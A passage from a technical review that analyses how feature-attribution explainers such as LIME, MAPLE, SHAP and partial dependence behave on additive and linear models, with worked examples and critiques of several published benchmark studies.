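where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the samples, $\xi$ is the input, and $\nu$ is in the same units as the feature. The weighted sample is still normal. For a normal distribution, the least-squares slope equals the average derivative of the function (a result known as Stein's lemma). The derivative of $3x_2^2$ is $6x_2$, so its average is $6\tilde\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, $\xi = 0.5$ and $\nu$ measured in standard deviations, LIME's slope for $x_2$ without the ridge penalty is

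$$\frac{3}{1 + \nu^2}.$$

For the quadratic term, a very narrow kernel gives the tangent slope of 3, and a very wide one gives 0, the slope of the best-fitting straight line over the whole data set. The slope for $x_1$ is 2 at every width because the derivative of $2x_1$ is 2 everywhere.

The ridge penalty adds a second influence. It multiplies each slope by roughly $S/(S + \lambda)$, where $S$ is the total weight of the samples times the weighted variance of the standardised feature. A narrow kernel makes both factors small. The following values are for 5,000 samples and $\lambda = 1$:

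| Kernel width (standard deviations) | Slope for $x_2$, no ridge | Slope for $x_2$, with ridge | Slope × value, with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.97 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 2.82 | 2.53 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With these settings, LIME never reaches the tangent answer of 1.5. As the kernel narrows, the product peaks at about 1.3 and then falls back towards 0.

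At a width of exactly one standard deviation, slope times value is 0.75, which is correct, but only by a coincidence of the parabola. A narrow width gives a slope twice as steep as it should be for slope times value to be correct, and a width of 1 halves that slope at every input. For a cubic term, no single width corrects the slope at every input.

Garreau and von Luxburg give the software's default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, which is 1.22 in the example. Increasing the width with $d$ keeps the samples from having too little weight. With ten features and a width of 0.5, the 5,000 samples would have a total weight of about 0.03 for an input at a typical distance from the mean, on a scale where one sample exactly at the input has weight 1. The ridge penalty would then shrink the slopes almost to zero. But the larger width also makes the explanation depend on the number of columns.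 If the table had eight more columns, even ones that the model ignores, the default slope for $x_2$ would drop from 1.20 to 0.35, and slope times value from 0.60 to 0.18, although the effect of $x_2$ would be the same.

The software can also centre its samples on the input. The weighted sample is then centred there at any width, so the slope fitted to $3x_2^2$ stays at 3 apart from ridge shrinkage. The width would still matter for effects that are not quadratic.

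Ridge shrinkage removes less than 0.1% of the slope at the default width in the example. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the flatness of LIME's curves on real data to ridge, but with their 1,000 samples the same formula gives shrinkage of less than 1% for a typical input. Averaging over a wide kernel seems a more likely cause.

Sampling noise is also modest here. With 5,000 samples at the default width, a standard large-sample calculation gives a standard error of about 0.04 for the slope of $x_2$ and about 0.02 for the slope of $x_1$. The effect of $x_1$ is exactly linear, but its slope still has sampling error because the curvature in the effect of $x_2$ leaves residuals that can shift the estimate.

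### Two ways to turn a slope into an amount

Carmichael and Scheirer multiply the slope by the feature's value, while Selbæk and Hammer multiply it by the value minus the training mean. Both features in the running example have mean 0, so the two products are the same. The products differ if we add 10 to both features. The model is then $2(u_1 - 10) + 3(u_2 - 10)^2$, the input is $(10.5, 10.5)$, and the outputs are unchanged.

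| Conversion of the tangent slopes | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope × value | 21 | 31.5 |
| Slope × distance from the mean | 1 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the slope by the feature's value assumes that the effect is a straight line through the origin. The 21 is defensible if we write the first term as $2u_1$ and move the −20 to the constant, but the 31.5 has no such justification. Its error grows as the data move further from zero, which matters for a feature such as a calendar year. Carmichael and Scheirer mostly avoid this problem because their synthetic features run from −1 to 1 and they standardise the real data before training.

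Slope times distance from the mean does not depend on where the scale starts. It assumes a straight line between the mean and the input, and it measures the change from the effect at the average value, whereas SHAP measures it from the average effect. These baselines are the same for a linear effect, but for $3x_2^2$ the effect at the mean value is 0 and the average effect is 1. In the example, the LIME value for $x_2$ is positive at every finite kernel width while the SHAP value is −0.25, so the two can have opposite signs at a single input, although Selbæk and Hammer describe the converted LIME value as directly comparable to a Shapley value.

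Their full procedure corrects the sign. It averages converted values from many inputs into a curve, then centres the curve. With a very narrow kernel and no ridge penalty, the curve for $x_2$ is $6x_2^2$, and centring subtracts its mean of 2. At $x_2 = 0.5$ this gives −0.5, which is twice the true effect.

### Binned LIME returns something else

With binning, which is the default, each coefficient belongs to a yes/no variable ("in the same bin as the input"). It is a difference between two average outputs, so the slope interpretation no longer applies. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows, ignoring the ridge penalty. For a model with main effects only, their formula simplifies to

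$$\beta_j = m_j(b^*) - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq b^*} m_j(b),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins, $b^*$ is the input's bin, and $m_j(b)$ is the average of the effect $f_j$ over the values sampled in bin $b$. No other feature's effect appears. The kernel width does not appear either. The default weights depend only on how many features are in the wrong bin, so all the wrong bins of one feature get equal weight, and the width cancels. Garreau and von Luxburg note this for linear functions, and the algebra is the same for any main effect.

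The bins hold equal shares of the data, so the average of the $m_j(b)$ is close to the average effect $\bar f_j$. This gives

$$\beta_j \approx \frac{p}{p-1}\big(m_j(b^*) - \bar f_j\big).$$

With the default of four bins, LIME's coefficient for a feature is about 4/3 of that feature's centred effect, averaged over the quarter of the data in the same bin as the input. The coefficient is already in units of the model's output, so multiplying it by the feature's value would be a mistake.

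LIME's averaging is coarse, so its coefficients can jump at bin edges. In the example, the bin edges are at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the input sits on an edge. The coefficients are 0.67 and −1 at $(0.49, 0.49)$ but 2 and 1 at $(0.51, 0.51)$, while the centred effects stay near 1 and −0.25. Within a bin, LIME gives every input the same explanation, up to sampling noise, however much the model's output varies there. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the jumps at the edges may explain the instability of LIME that other researchers had reported.

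Garreau and von Luxburg also describe a case in which LIME's coefficients cancel out. For a linear model on data spread uniformly from −10 to 10, with an input near the centre, LIME gave clearly non-zero coefficients with four bins, but all ten coefficients were near zero with five. They object that changing the number of bins should not erase a meaningful feature. If the coefficients are read as contributions, though, the five-bin answer is more accurate. At $x_j = 0.1$, the centred contribution of the term $\lambda_j x_j$ is $0.1\lambda_j$, while five bins give 0 and four bins give about $3.3\lambda_j$.

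Features the model does not use get a coefficient of 0, up to sampling noise. For an additive model, this follows from the formula because an unused feature contributes a constant, which has the same average in every bin. Garreau and von Luxburg proved it for any bounded model and confirmed it on a wine-quality model they had built to ignore six of its features.

The kernel width cancels out of the binned coefficients when a model has only main effects, but it can affect them when the model has interactions. On a kernel regressor, a smooth non-additive model, they found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied. A binned coefficient that changes with the width by more than sampling noise is therefore evidence of an interaction, provided that the kernel is wide enough for ridge shrinkage to be negligible. They also found misleading coefficients for models with a single bump in two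 dimensions. An input far from the bump can get a large positive coefficient for a feature just because it shares that feature's bin with the bump, even though the model is flat around the input.

The earlier analysis in *Explaining the Explainer* gives a less favourable picture, because there the weights use the actual distance to the input. For a linear model, each coefficient in the explanation is then the model's own coefficient times a factor, which is the feature's weighted average inside the input's bin minus its weighted average outside. This factor depends on the kernel width. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight unused features and a width of 1, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally steep in both features. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ vanished because the weighted sample is centred on the middle of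 the bin, which makes the averages inside and outside equal.

### MAPLE

In MAPLE, a tree ensemble chooses the neighbourhood from real data points. Plumb and colleagues train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each see a random part of the data, on the black box's predictions. If $L_k$ is the leaf of tree $k$ that contains the input, and $|L_k|$ is the number of data points in that leaf, the weight of data point $i$ is

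$$w_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k:\, i \in L_k} \frac{1}{|L_k|},$$

where $K$ is the number of trees and the sum runs only over the trees that put the point in the input's leaf. Each tree thus shares out one unit of weight among the points in the input's leaf, and MAPLE averages the shares over the trees.

MAPLE ranks features by how much the trees' first splits on them reduce impurity, which for a numerical output means variance. This favours monotone effects. In the example, the best first split on $x_1$ reduces the variance by 1.0, out of the 1.33 that $2x_1$ contributes. The best first split on $x_2$ reduces it by only 0.25 out of 0.80, because a single cut cannot separate the two arms of a parabola from its middle. For a pure interaction such as $x_1x_2$, with independent features of mean 0, a first split on either feature does not reduce the variance. Plumb and colleagues cite a guarantee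 for this selection method that assumes an additive model. A feature that MAPLE drops gets no contribution.

The published formula for the final regression has no ridge penalty, but the implementation that Carmichael and Scheirer ran does. They set the penalty to 0.001 and used 200 trees with at least 10 points per leaf. The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the weights. In the published formula the weights sum to 1, so if a feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 among the neighbours, the penalty would shrink its slope by 9%. If the code instead added up the trees' weights without dividing by 200, the slope would shrink by 0.05%.

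If the neighbours' values of $x_2$ lie symmetrically around 0.5, MAPLE's slope for $x_2$ is 3 regardless of the neighbourhood's width, and multiplying the slope by the value 0.5 again gives 1.5. Near the edge of the data, the neighbours can all lie on one side of the input. For an input with $x_2 = 1$ and neighbours spread evenly from 0.7 to 1, MAPLE's slope is 5.1, while the tangent's slope is 6.

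Steps are harder for MAPLE. The forest tends to split exactly at a step, so all the neighbours lie on the same side of it and the slope is close to 0. Plumb and colleagues warn that a zero coefficient can mean either that a feature is inactive or that it has a step effect. They suggest plotting where the neighbours lie. If the input is far from the middle of its neighbourhood, there is probably a boundary nearby.

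Their 2018 experiments compared MAPLE with LIME on several data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data. The measure of fidelity was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x' \sim p_x}\big[\text{loss}\big(\text{exp}_x(x'),\, \text{pred}(x')\big)\big],$$

which asks how well the explanation made at $x$ predicts the black box's output at nearby points $x'$. Testing only at $x$ itself would not do, they argue, since an explanation with zero coefficients and the right intercept would get a perfect score. MAPLE's explanations were more faithful than LIME's by this measure. But the measure rewards good slopes and never looks at contributions. The tangent plane at the start would score almost perfectly on close neighbours while crediting $x_2$ with twice its true term.

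### How much of the error is a different question

For many purposes the user needs a slope. If $x_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the output rises by 0.33. The tangent slope predicts a rise of 0.30, while the SHAP value of −0.25 does not indicate the direction of the change. Sarpong and Commey argue that the choice of neighbourhood is part of the definition of an attribution, and that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed. On this view, a test that marks LIME down for returning 1.5 where the true term is 0.75 compares it with a quantity it does not estimate.

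That is a fair defence of the tangent slope, but a weaker one of LIME's default slope of 1.2, which predicts a rise of 0.12, about a third of the true rise. One can call 1.2 the correct average slope over a wide neighbourhood, but few users choose that neighbourhood on purpose, and its width depends on how many columns the table has. The defence does not cover ridge shrinkage or sampling noise, which distort the estimate whichever slope the user wants.

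On a known formula, a tester can separate the parts. The exact gradient gives the tangent slope, a fit without ridge gives the effect of the width, and repeated runs give the noise. For the contribution of $x_2$, with slope times value as the conversion and noise left out:

| | Default width, two features | Default width, ten features | Width 0.1, two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| True term | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
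| Slope in place of contribution | +0.750 | +0.750 | +0.750 |
| Averaging over the neighbourhood | −0.900 | −1.324 | −0.015 |
| Ridge shrinkage | 0.000 | 0.000 | −1.204 |
| LIME's value | 0.600 | 0.176 | 0.281 |

With two features and default settings, LIME is off by only 0.15, because two errors of 0.75 and 0.90 nearly cancel. A low error score on such a model is therefore weak evidence that LIME measures contributions. Tuning the kernel width to minimise the score would mostly make the two errors cancel more closely.

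## Tests on formulas, additive networks and linear models

The algebra above shows what each explainer should return on an additive model. Carmichael and Scheirer measured what the software does return, on 2,000 generated formulas and on additive models trained on four real data sets. They concluded that every explainer eventually fails, though SHAP fails least. Part of that conclusion agrees with the algebra, but part seems to come from how they scored the explainers.

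### Matching effects before comparing them

An explainer that gives one number per feature has no separate number for an interaction, so a tester cannot compare its output with the model's true effects term by term. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm instead links each of the model's effects to every explainer effect that shares a feature with it, and groups all effects that are linked directly or indirectly. It then compares the sum of the true contributions in each group with the sum of the explained ones. If the explainer reports effects for exactly the same features and interactions as the model, the algorithm compares them one by one.

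For $F(x) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$ with independent features of mean 0, the true contributions of the two terms at the input $(0.5, 0.8, 0.5)$ are 1 and 0.4, and the SHAP values of the three features are 1, 0.2 and 0.2. MatchEffects groups each term with the SHAP values of the features it contains, so it compares 1 with 1 and 0.4 with 0.2 + 0.2, and SHAP gets a perfect score. An explainer that returned 1, 5 and −4.6 would also get a perfect score, because the algorithm compares only the total for each group.

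For this reason Carmichael and Scheirer also score the matching itself. For each line, they divide the number of features the two effects share by the number that appear in either effect. They average these ratios within each group and then across groups. In the example, the first group has a ratio of 1 and the second has two ratios of 1/2, so the score is 0.75.

Adding a term $x_1x_2$ to the model would join all three features into one group with five lines and lower the score to 0.6. The drop is small, but the test would become much less informative, because it would compare only one total with the model's whole output, and SHAP values match that total by construction. Cosine distance would also be of little use, since for two single numbers it is 0 if their signs agree and 2 if they don't.

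This was mostly not a problem on the real data. The explainers that use every feature scored about 0.98 on Boston housing and 0.97 on COMPAS, so nearly every group there was a single feature. On MNIST every explainer scored exactly 0.5, as expected if each true effect involves two pixels and each explained effect involves one. MAPLE scored 0.21 on Boston and 0.29 on COMPAS because its feature selection keeps few features.

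### 2,000 generated formulas

Each formula had 2 to 1,024 features, up to 95% of which had no effect on its output. A random generator applied nonlinear functions, such as a square, a logarithm or a hyperbolic cosine, to some features and combined others into interactions of two or three, usually by multiplication. The number of interactions ranged from none to half the number of features. Carmichael and Scheirer drew every feature independently and uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, with $500\sqrt{d}$ rows for $d$ features, or about 700 rows for the smallest formulas and 16,000 for the largest. They discarded 16 formulas that produced values other than real numbers.

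The explainers were not tuned. LIME drew 5,000 samples and could use all features. The SHAP explainer was Kernel SHAP, and its background data were the centres of 100 clusters of rows found by k-means. For PDP, a feature's contribution was the height of its curve at the feature's actual value.

No explainer managed all the formulas:

| | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
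| Share of formulas explained | 82% | 39% | 80% | 91% | 40% |

MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory. Both exceeded the two-week limit, while LIME finished in about 6 hours, SHAP in about 18 hours and PDP in six days. The other failures typically happened because an explainer evaluated a formula where it is undefined, for example by taking the logarithm of a negative number. LIME is especially prone to this because some of its 5,000 samples will almost certainly fall outside the domain of a logarithm or square root, and one undefined value can spoil the fit.

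This means LIME tends to fail on formulas that contain logarithms or square roots. By the generator's published weights, these make up about 27% of the nonlinear one-feature functions. A formula with ten nonlinear one-feature functions therefore has only about a 4% chance of containing neither (ignoring cases where another function, such as an absolute value, keeps the argument positive), so the large formulas that LIME could explain were unusually simple. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that this is why LIME's error seems to fall as the number of features grows. The same problem affects comparisons of the explainers' average errors, because each average covers a different set of formulas. This probably puts SHAP at a disadvantage, since it explained the most formulas, yet it still had the lowest error.

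Carmichael and Scheirer measured error by cosine distance and by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the true and explained contributions, which also reflects their size. Both errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. LIME and MAPLE swapped ranks depending on the measure. SHAPR handled interactions much worse than SHAP, which surprised the researchers. Because the features here are independent, conditional and marginal SHAP have the same correct values, so the gap must come from how SHAPR estimates the conditional distributions.

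### Additive models on real data

The real data sets were Boston housing (house values), COMPAS (reoffending), FICO (repayment of home-equity credit) and a reduced version of MNIST (the handwritten digits 0, 1, 5 and 8, shrunk to 12 by 10 pixels). On the first three, Carmichael and Scheirer trained a GAM and an additive neural network. On MNIST they trained a convolutional network whose first layer processes two pixels at a time, so that its output is a sum of two-pixel effects. The table gives the average cosine distance between the true contributions and those each explainer produced. SHAPR has no values for COMPAS and FICO because the version Carmichael and Scheirer used could not handle categorical features.

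| Data | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston | Network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO | GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO | Network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
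| MNIST | Network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

A cosine distance of 1 means that two vectors are at right angles, so the LIME and MAPLE explanations, with distances near 1, were almost unrelated to the true contributions in the FICO GAM.

Users would want to know how the Boston network uses B, a feature calculated from the proportion of Black residents in a town, but explanation errors can hide this. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the root-mean-square error between each explainer's curve for B and the true curve, and divided it by the interquartile range of the true contributions. The error was 0.129 for SHAP and 1.68 for SHAPR, whose values were very noisy. It was 3.04 for LIME, which recovered little more than the average contribution, and 3.59 for MAPLE, which missed the effect altogether.

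They also looked at the worst single explanation from each explainer, reasoning that the worst cases limit its use in high-stakes settings. On the Boston GAM, the worst explanations by PDP, LIME and SHAPR gave several effects the wrong sign. On MNIST, all five explainers, including SHAP, got at least a few signs wrong.

### Do accurate explainers explain faithfully?

An explainer's contributions add up to a prediction, and Carmichael and Scheirer asked whether explainers that predict well are also faithful. They report a rank correlation for each row of the table above: 0.995 and 0.351 for Boston, 0.8 and 1.0 for COMPAS, 0.2 and 0.8 for FICO, and 0.41 for MNIST. They conclude that an accurate explainer is not necessarily faithful.

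The two versions of the paper describe these numbers differently. The 2021 version correlates accuracy with cosine *distance*, so a positive value would mean that better predictors were less faithful. The 2023 text refers to cosine *similarity*, which reverses the meaning, although its table caption still reads "distance".

The second reading seems more likely. SHAP reproduces the model's output exactly, so it should rank first in accuracy if accuracy means closeness to that output. It also has the smallest distance in every row. With four explainers, as on COMPAS and FICO, the rank correlation between accuracy and distance could then be at most −0.2, but all four reported values are positive. On the second reading, these positive values mean that more accurate explainers were usually more faithful.

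In addition, the two Boston values, 0.995 and 0.351, must come from some other calculation, because a rank correlation over five explainers without ties is always a multiple of 0.1. These seven numbers are poor evidence for the conclusion, but the running example shows that it is true, since the tangent plane there predicts the output exactly while doubling a contribution.

### SHAP's error should be zero

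Every MatchEffects group is self-contained, so the group-sum result applies to it. After Carmichael and Scheirer add back the true mean, the group's marginal SHAP values should add up to exactly the true sum, even if features interact within the group or are correlated.

Carmichael and Scheirer do not draw this consequence, but it changes what their table means. The SHAP errors, between 0.000 and 0.003, show that the software's output matched the algebra. They also suggest that SHAP queried the classifiers on the additive log-odds scale, since probabilities would have produced larger errors. The test does not check how well SHAP divides an interaction, so the small errors are not evidence that it does this well. By the same argument, any larger SHAP error must come from estimation or implementation, not from interactions themselves.

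One possible explanation is the background data. The 100 cluster centres represent the rows well when there are few features, but with 64 features there are 4,000 rows, or an average of 40 per cluster. The rows in a cluster then differ in most respects, so its centre lies close to the middle of the data. By a rough calculation, the centres keep less than a fifth of each feature's variance. The term $3x^2$, which averages 1 over the rows, would then average less than 0.2 over the centres.

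This does no harm if the tester adds back the average over the same centres. If the tester uses the average over the rows, each such term is off by more than 0.8, and the problem grows with the number of features. Carmichael and Scheirer write that they estimate the mean "from the same data" that SHAP receives, which could mean either average. Subset sampling is another possible cause when interactions involve three features, but it is less likely on MNIST, because paired sampling makes Kernel SHAP exact for two-pixel effects.

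Their showcase of a SHAP failure, the formula $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, is harder to explain. They report an average cosine distance of 0.492 and a Euclidean distance of 2.54, with a deviation that grows rapidly as one of the features approaches 0. MatchEffects puts $x_1$ and $x_4$ in a single group, and the other two features are unused. The test therefore compares the model's output with the sum of all SHAP values plus the mean, and Kernel SHAP forces these to agree. An error in the mean would shift that sum by the same amount for every input, so it could not cause a deviation that grows near 0. The remaining explanation is the implementation, for example how it handles background values at which the logarithm is undefined or the ratio becomes very large. The example therefore does not show that SHAP cannot explain a ratio.

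### Constants that only SHAP receives

The correction for the mean also affects the comparison between explainers. Carmichael and Scheirer describe it for SHAP and SHAPR but mention no such correction for PDP. Without centring, a PDP value is off by a constant even when the curve has the right shape.

The error from this constant can grow with the number of features. Suppose half the features enter a formula as $x$ and half as $x^2$, all uniform on $[-1, 1]$. The average output rises by 1/6 with each feature, and so does the constant in the readings. Partial dependence recovers the shape of every curve perfectly, but the cosine distance between the readings and the true terms is about 0.5 with 16 features and 0.64 with 64. Carmichael and Scheirer note that some explained curves on the Boston data follow the true ones but are offset.

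LIME and MAPLE have a similar problem. Slope times value is always 0 at $x = 0$, but several functions in the generator, including the exponential and the hyperbolic cosine, equal 1 there. At $x = 0.5$, $\cosh x$ is 1.13 and its tangent slope times $x$ is 0.26, and most of the difference is a constant.

In a trained network the true constants are also arbitrary, since they can move between subnetworks without changing the output. To see what this does to the scores, write the running example in two ways:

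$$2x_1 + 3x_2^2 = (2x_1 + 5) + (3x_2^2 - 5).$$

At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the true terms are $(1, 0.75)$ in the first version and $(6, -4.25)$ in the second. The explainers return the same numbers either way. Their cosine distances from the truth are:

| Explainer's output | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Raw PDP readings (2, 0.75) | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| LIME, default width (1, 0.6) | 0.01 | 0.60 |
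| MAPLE, tangent slopes (1, 1.5) | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| SHAP with true means added back | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SHAP stays at 0 because the correction supplies the constants from the ground truth.

It is unclear how much of the published gap this explains. Large constants in the spline terms would explain why PDP, LIME and MAPLE did worse on the GAMs than on the networks, but so would more strongly curved effects. Carmichael and Scheirer have published their code, so it should be possible to check whether they centred the PDP curves. A fairer test would centre every true effect and every explainer's curve over the same data before computing distances.

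PDP would still miss the product of two independent features with mean 0, and multiplying slopes by feature values would still misstate curved effects. SHAP would probably still rank first, though perhaps not by two orders of magnitude.

### Linear regression, logistic regression and naive Bayes

A linear model has neither curvature nor interactions, so it should be the easiest test. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, used 20 regression and 20 classification data sets. For linear regression, they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its value, $w_jx_j$. For logistic regression, they used the same product on the log-odds scale and applied the explainers to the log-odds so that the scales matched. They also tested Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that models each feature with one normal distribution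 per class. Its log-odds are a sum over features, and each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities at the feature's value.

The explainers were LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. Rahnama and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute size of their contributions and computed the rank correlation between the true and the explained ranking. The averages over data sets were:

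| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

In *evaluating local explanations with mias*, a blog post about the study, Rahnama sets the threshold for a faithful explainer at 0.7. LIME and SHAP pass it for linear regression but clearly fail it for the two classifiers. The paper concludes that nobody should trust these explanations in their current state for high-stakes classification.

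That conclusion is puzzling, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are a linear function. LIME and SHAP use only the data and the model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish this function from a linear regression with the same weights. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the explainers fail because they fit linear surrogates to probabilities, or because logistic regression has more complex decision boundaries. Neither explanation applies if the explainers queried the log-odds.

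The data sets differ, however. Six of the 20 classification data sets have no categorical features. Splitting the published logistic-regression scores accordingly gives these averages:

| Classification data sets | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with numerical features only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Almost all of the failure occurs on data with categorical features, so it has little to do with classification. Rahnama and colleagues noticed that scores fall as the number of categorical features rises, but they still present the contrast as one between types of model.

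A difference in baseline probably explains part of this. For a linear model the correct SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean. Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features, so their means are 0 and the SHAP value equals $w_jx_j$. They turned each categorical feature into yes/no columns, one per category, and the means of these columns are not 0. Suppose a model has one numerical feature and a colour with four equally common values, and the input is yellow:

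| Column | Weight | Value | True term | Correct SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Blue | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Green | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Yellow | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The SHAP values are right, since not being red lowers the log-odds compared with the average row. But the rank correlation between their absolute values and those of the true terms is −0.34. Adding each weight times its column's mean to the corresponding SHAP value would give the true terms exactly.

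The baseline matters for naive Bayes even without categorical features, because its terms do not generally average 0 on standardised data. When the two classes have different variances, the terms are also curved, which makes them harder for LIME.

Preprocessing has a similar effect. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version with only the 20 classification data sets, reports that LIME's average on logistic regression fell from 0.497 with standardised features to 0.15 with min-max scaling. The models' test accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling moves the zero point of each feature, which changes $w_jx_j$. The centred contribution does not depend on the zero point, so centring would have removed this part of the effect.

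### Results that the algebra rules out

The baseline cannot explain all of the study's results. LPI averages $F(\text{altered input}) - F(x)$ over the replacement values of one feature. On a model without interactions, this equals $\bar f_j - f_j(x_j)$, which is the marginal SHAP value with its sign reversed. The ranking uses absolute values, so SHAP and LPI should get the same score on every data set if they use the same background rows. But on linear regression, SHAP scored 0.845 and LPI −0.105 on an earthquake data set, and SHAP scored 0.926 and LPI 0.997 on the Kin8Fh data set.

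Rahnama and colleagues class LPI as non-additive and were surprised that it sometimes beats the additive explainers. But LPI is additive on these models, so the differences must come from sampling, settings or the comparison itself.

Another table in the study suggests that the problem lies in the comparison. SHAP's average on linear regression drops from 0.920 to 0.075 when cosine similarity replaces rank correlation. For a linear model with standardised features, correct SHAP values equal the true terms, so the cosine should be close to 1. A value near 0 means the signs are close to random, although the sizes are in nearly the right order.

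Both numbers could arise if the code multiplied the SHAP value by the feature's actual value. The paper defines accuracy as the similarity between $\phi_jx_j$ and the true term, and according to a footnote, $x_j$ is a yes/no variable for LIME and SHAP. Using the actual value instead would compare $w_jx_j^2$ with $w_jx_j$. With standardised features, the signs would agree about half the time, so the average cosine would be near 0, while the rank correlation of the absolute sizes would be roughly 0.9. This conjecture could be checked against the published code.

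The scores also changed a lot between the two versions. For logistic regression on the Titanic data, LIME's score fell from 0.779 in 2021 to −0.017 in 2023, and its average over the same 20 data sets fell from 0.497 to 0.258. Scores were lower on the data sets with categorical features in both versions, but LIME's average on them fell from 0.39 to 0.01. The descriptions of the two experiments are too similar to explain the drop. One difference is that the search for the models' settings used 10 trials in 2021 and 100 in 2023.

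SHAP's score on linear regression does fit the algebra well. It stayed constant regardless of the number of samples, as expected if Kernel SHAP has no subset-sampling error on a model without interactions. LIME's scores are also plausible, because it presumably kept its default bins, which preserve the order of contributions only roughly. In the 2021 version, Rahnama and colleagues state that passing in the log-odds was their only change to the software.

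LIME and SHAP usually rank features in nearly the right order, if the linear-regression scores are taken at face value. The classification scores are not evidence that the explainers fail on classifiers.

### Coefficients, gradients or contributions as the truth

Other researchers define the correct explanation differently in similar tests. The OpenXAI benchmark uses the weights of a logistic regression. Guidotti (2021) generates data from a known formula and uses the formula's derivatives as the correct explanation. Rahnama and colleagues object to both approaches, using the example $2x_1 - x_2$. Its weights and derivatives are the same at every input, so they argue that neither can be the correct *local* explanation, which should depend on the input.

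This objection is right for contributions but not for slopes. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so an explainer that reports slopes should return the same answer at every input. At the input $(-1, 1)$, the slopes in this example are $(2, -1)$ and the contributions are $(-2, -1)$. The cosine distance between them is 1.6, so an explainer that recovered one perfectly would look almost completely wrong if scored against the other.

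What an explainer should return follows from its definition. Lundberg and Lee define additive feature attribution by a linear function of yes/no variables, which record whether each feature is present, so a weight or a gradient is the wrong standard for SHAP. For unbinned LIME and MAPLE, which fit slopes, the gradient is a reasonable standard. In the running example, $2x_1 + 3x_2^2$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the candidates are:

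| Candidate for the truth | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output that should match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | Local slopes in a very small neighbourhood |
| Gradient × value | 1 | 1.5 | The same slopes times the feature values |
| Term of the formula | 1 | 0.75 | SHAP or centred PDP with the true means added back |
| Centred term | 1 | −0.25 | SHAP or centred PDP |

Scoring the correct SHAP values against the gradient would give a cosine distance of 0.66, about as bad as LIME's result on the Boston GAM.

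In Guidotti's procedure, as Rahnama and colleagues describe it, the tester finds the point on the trained model's decision boundary closest to the input and evaluates the derivative of the data-generating formula there. Even an explainer that reports the model's derivatives perfectly can therefore lose points, either because the model learned something other than the formula or because the derivative at the boundary differs from the derivative at the input.

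## Tests on ordinary neural networks trained on a known formula

An ordinary neural network has no list of terms to check an explanation against, but a tester can train it on data generated from a known formula and compare the explanation with that formula. One benchmark, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), does this with sums of separate functions and a synthetic climate problem. The network may not have learned the formula accurately, so a mismatch can come from an error in either the network or the explainer.

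Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem. He describes a benchmark with clustered data in which one feature is irrelevant to a cluster under the recipe, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary depends on that feature. An explainer that correctly reports this dependence gets a lower score. Akhavan Rahnama concludes that only models with a readable formula avoid the problem, but an experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks can also be quite useful for testing explainers.

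### An additive formula and two imperfect networks

Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 samples from the formula

$$\begin{aligned}F_1(x) ={}& 3x_1 + x_2^3 + x_8^4 + e^{-2x_4^2} + 2\cos(\pi x_8) - \pi^{x_3} \\ &+ x_6\log|x_6| + \max(0, x_7) + \sqrt{2|x_7|} + \frac{1}{2+|x_5|}.\end{aligned}$$

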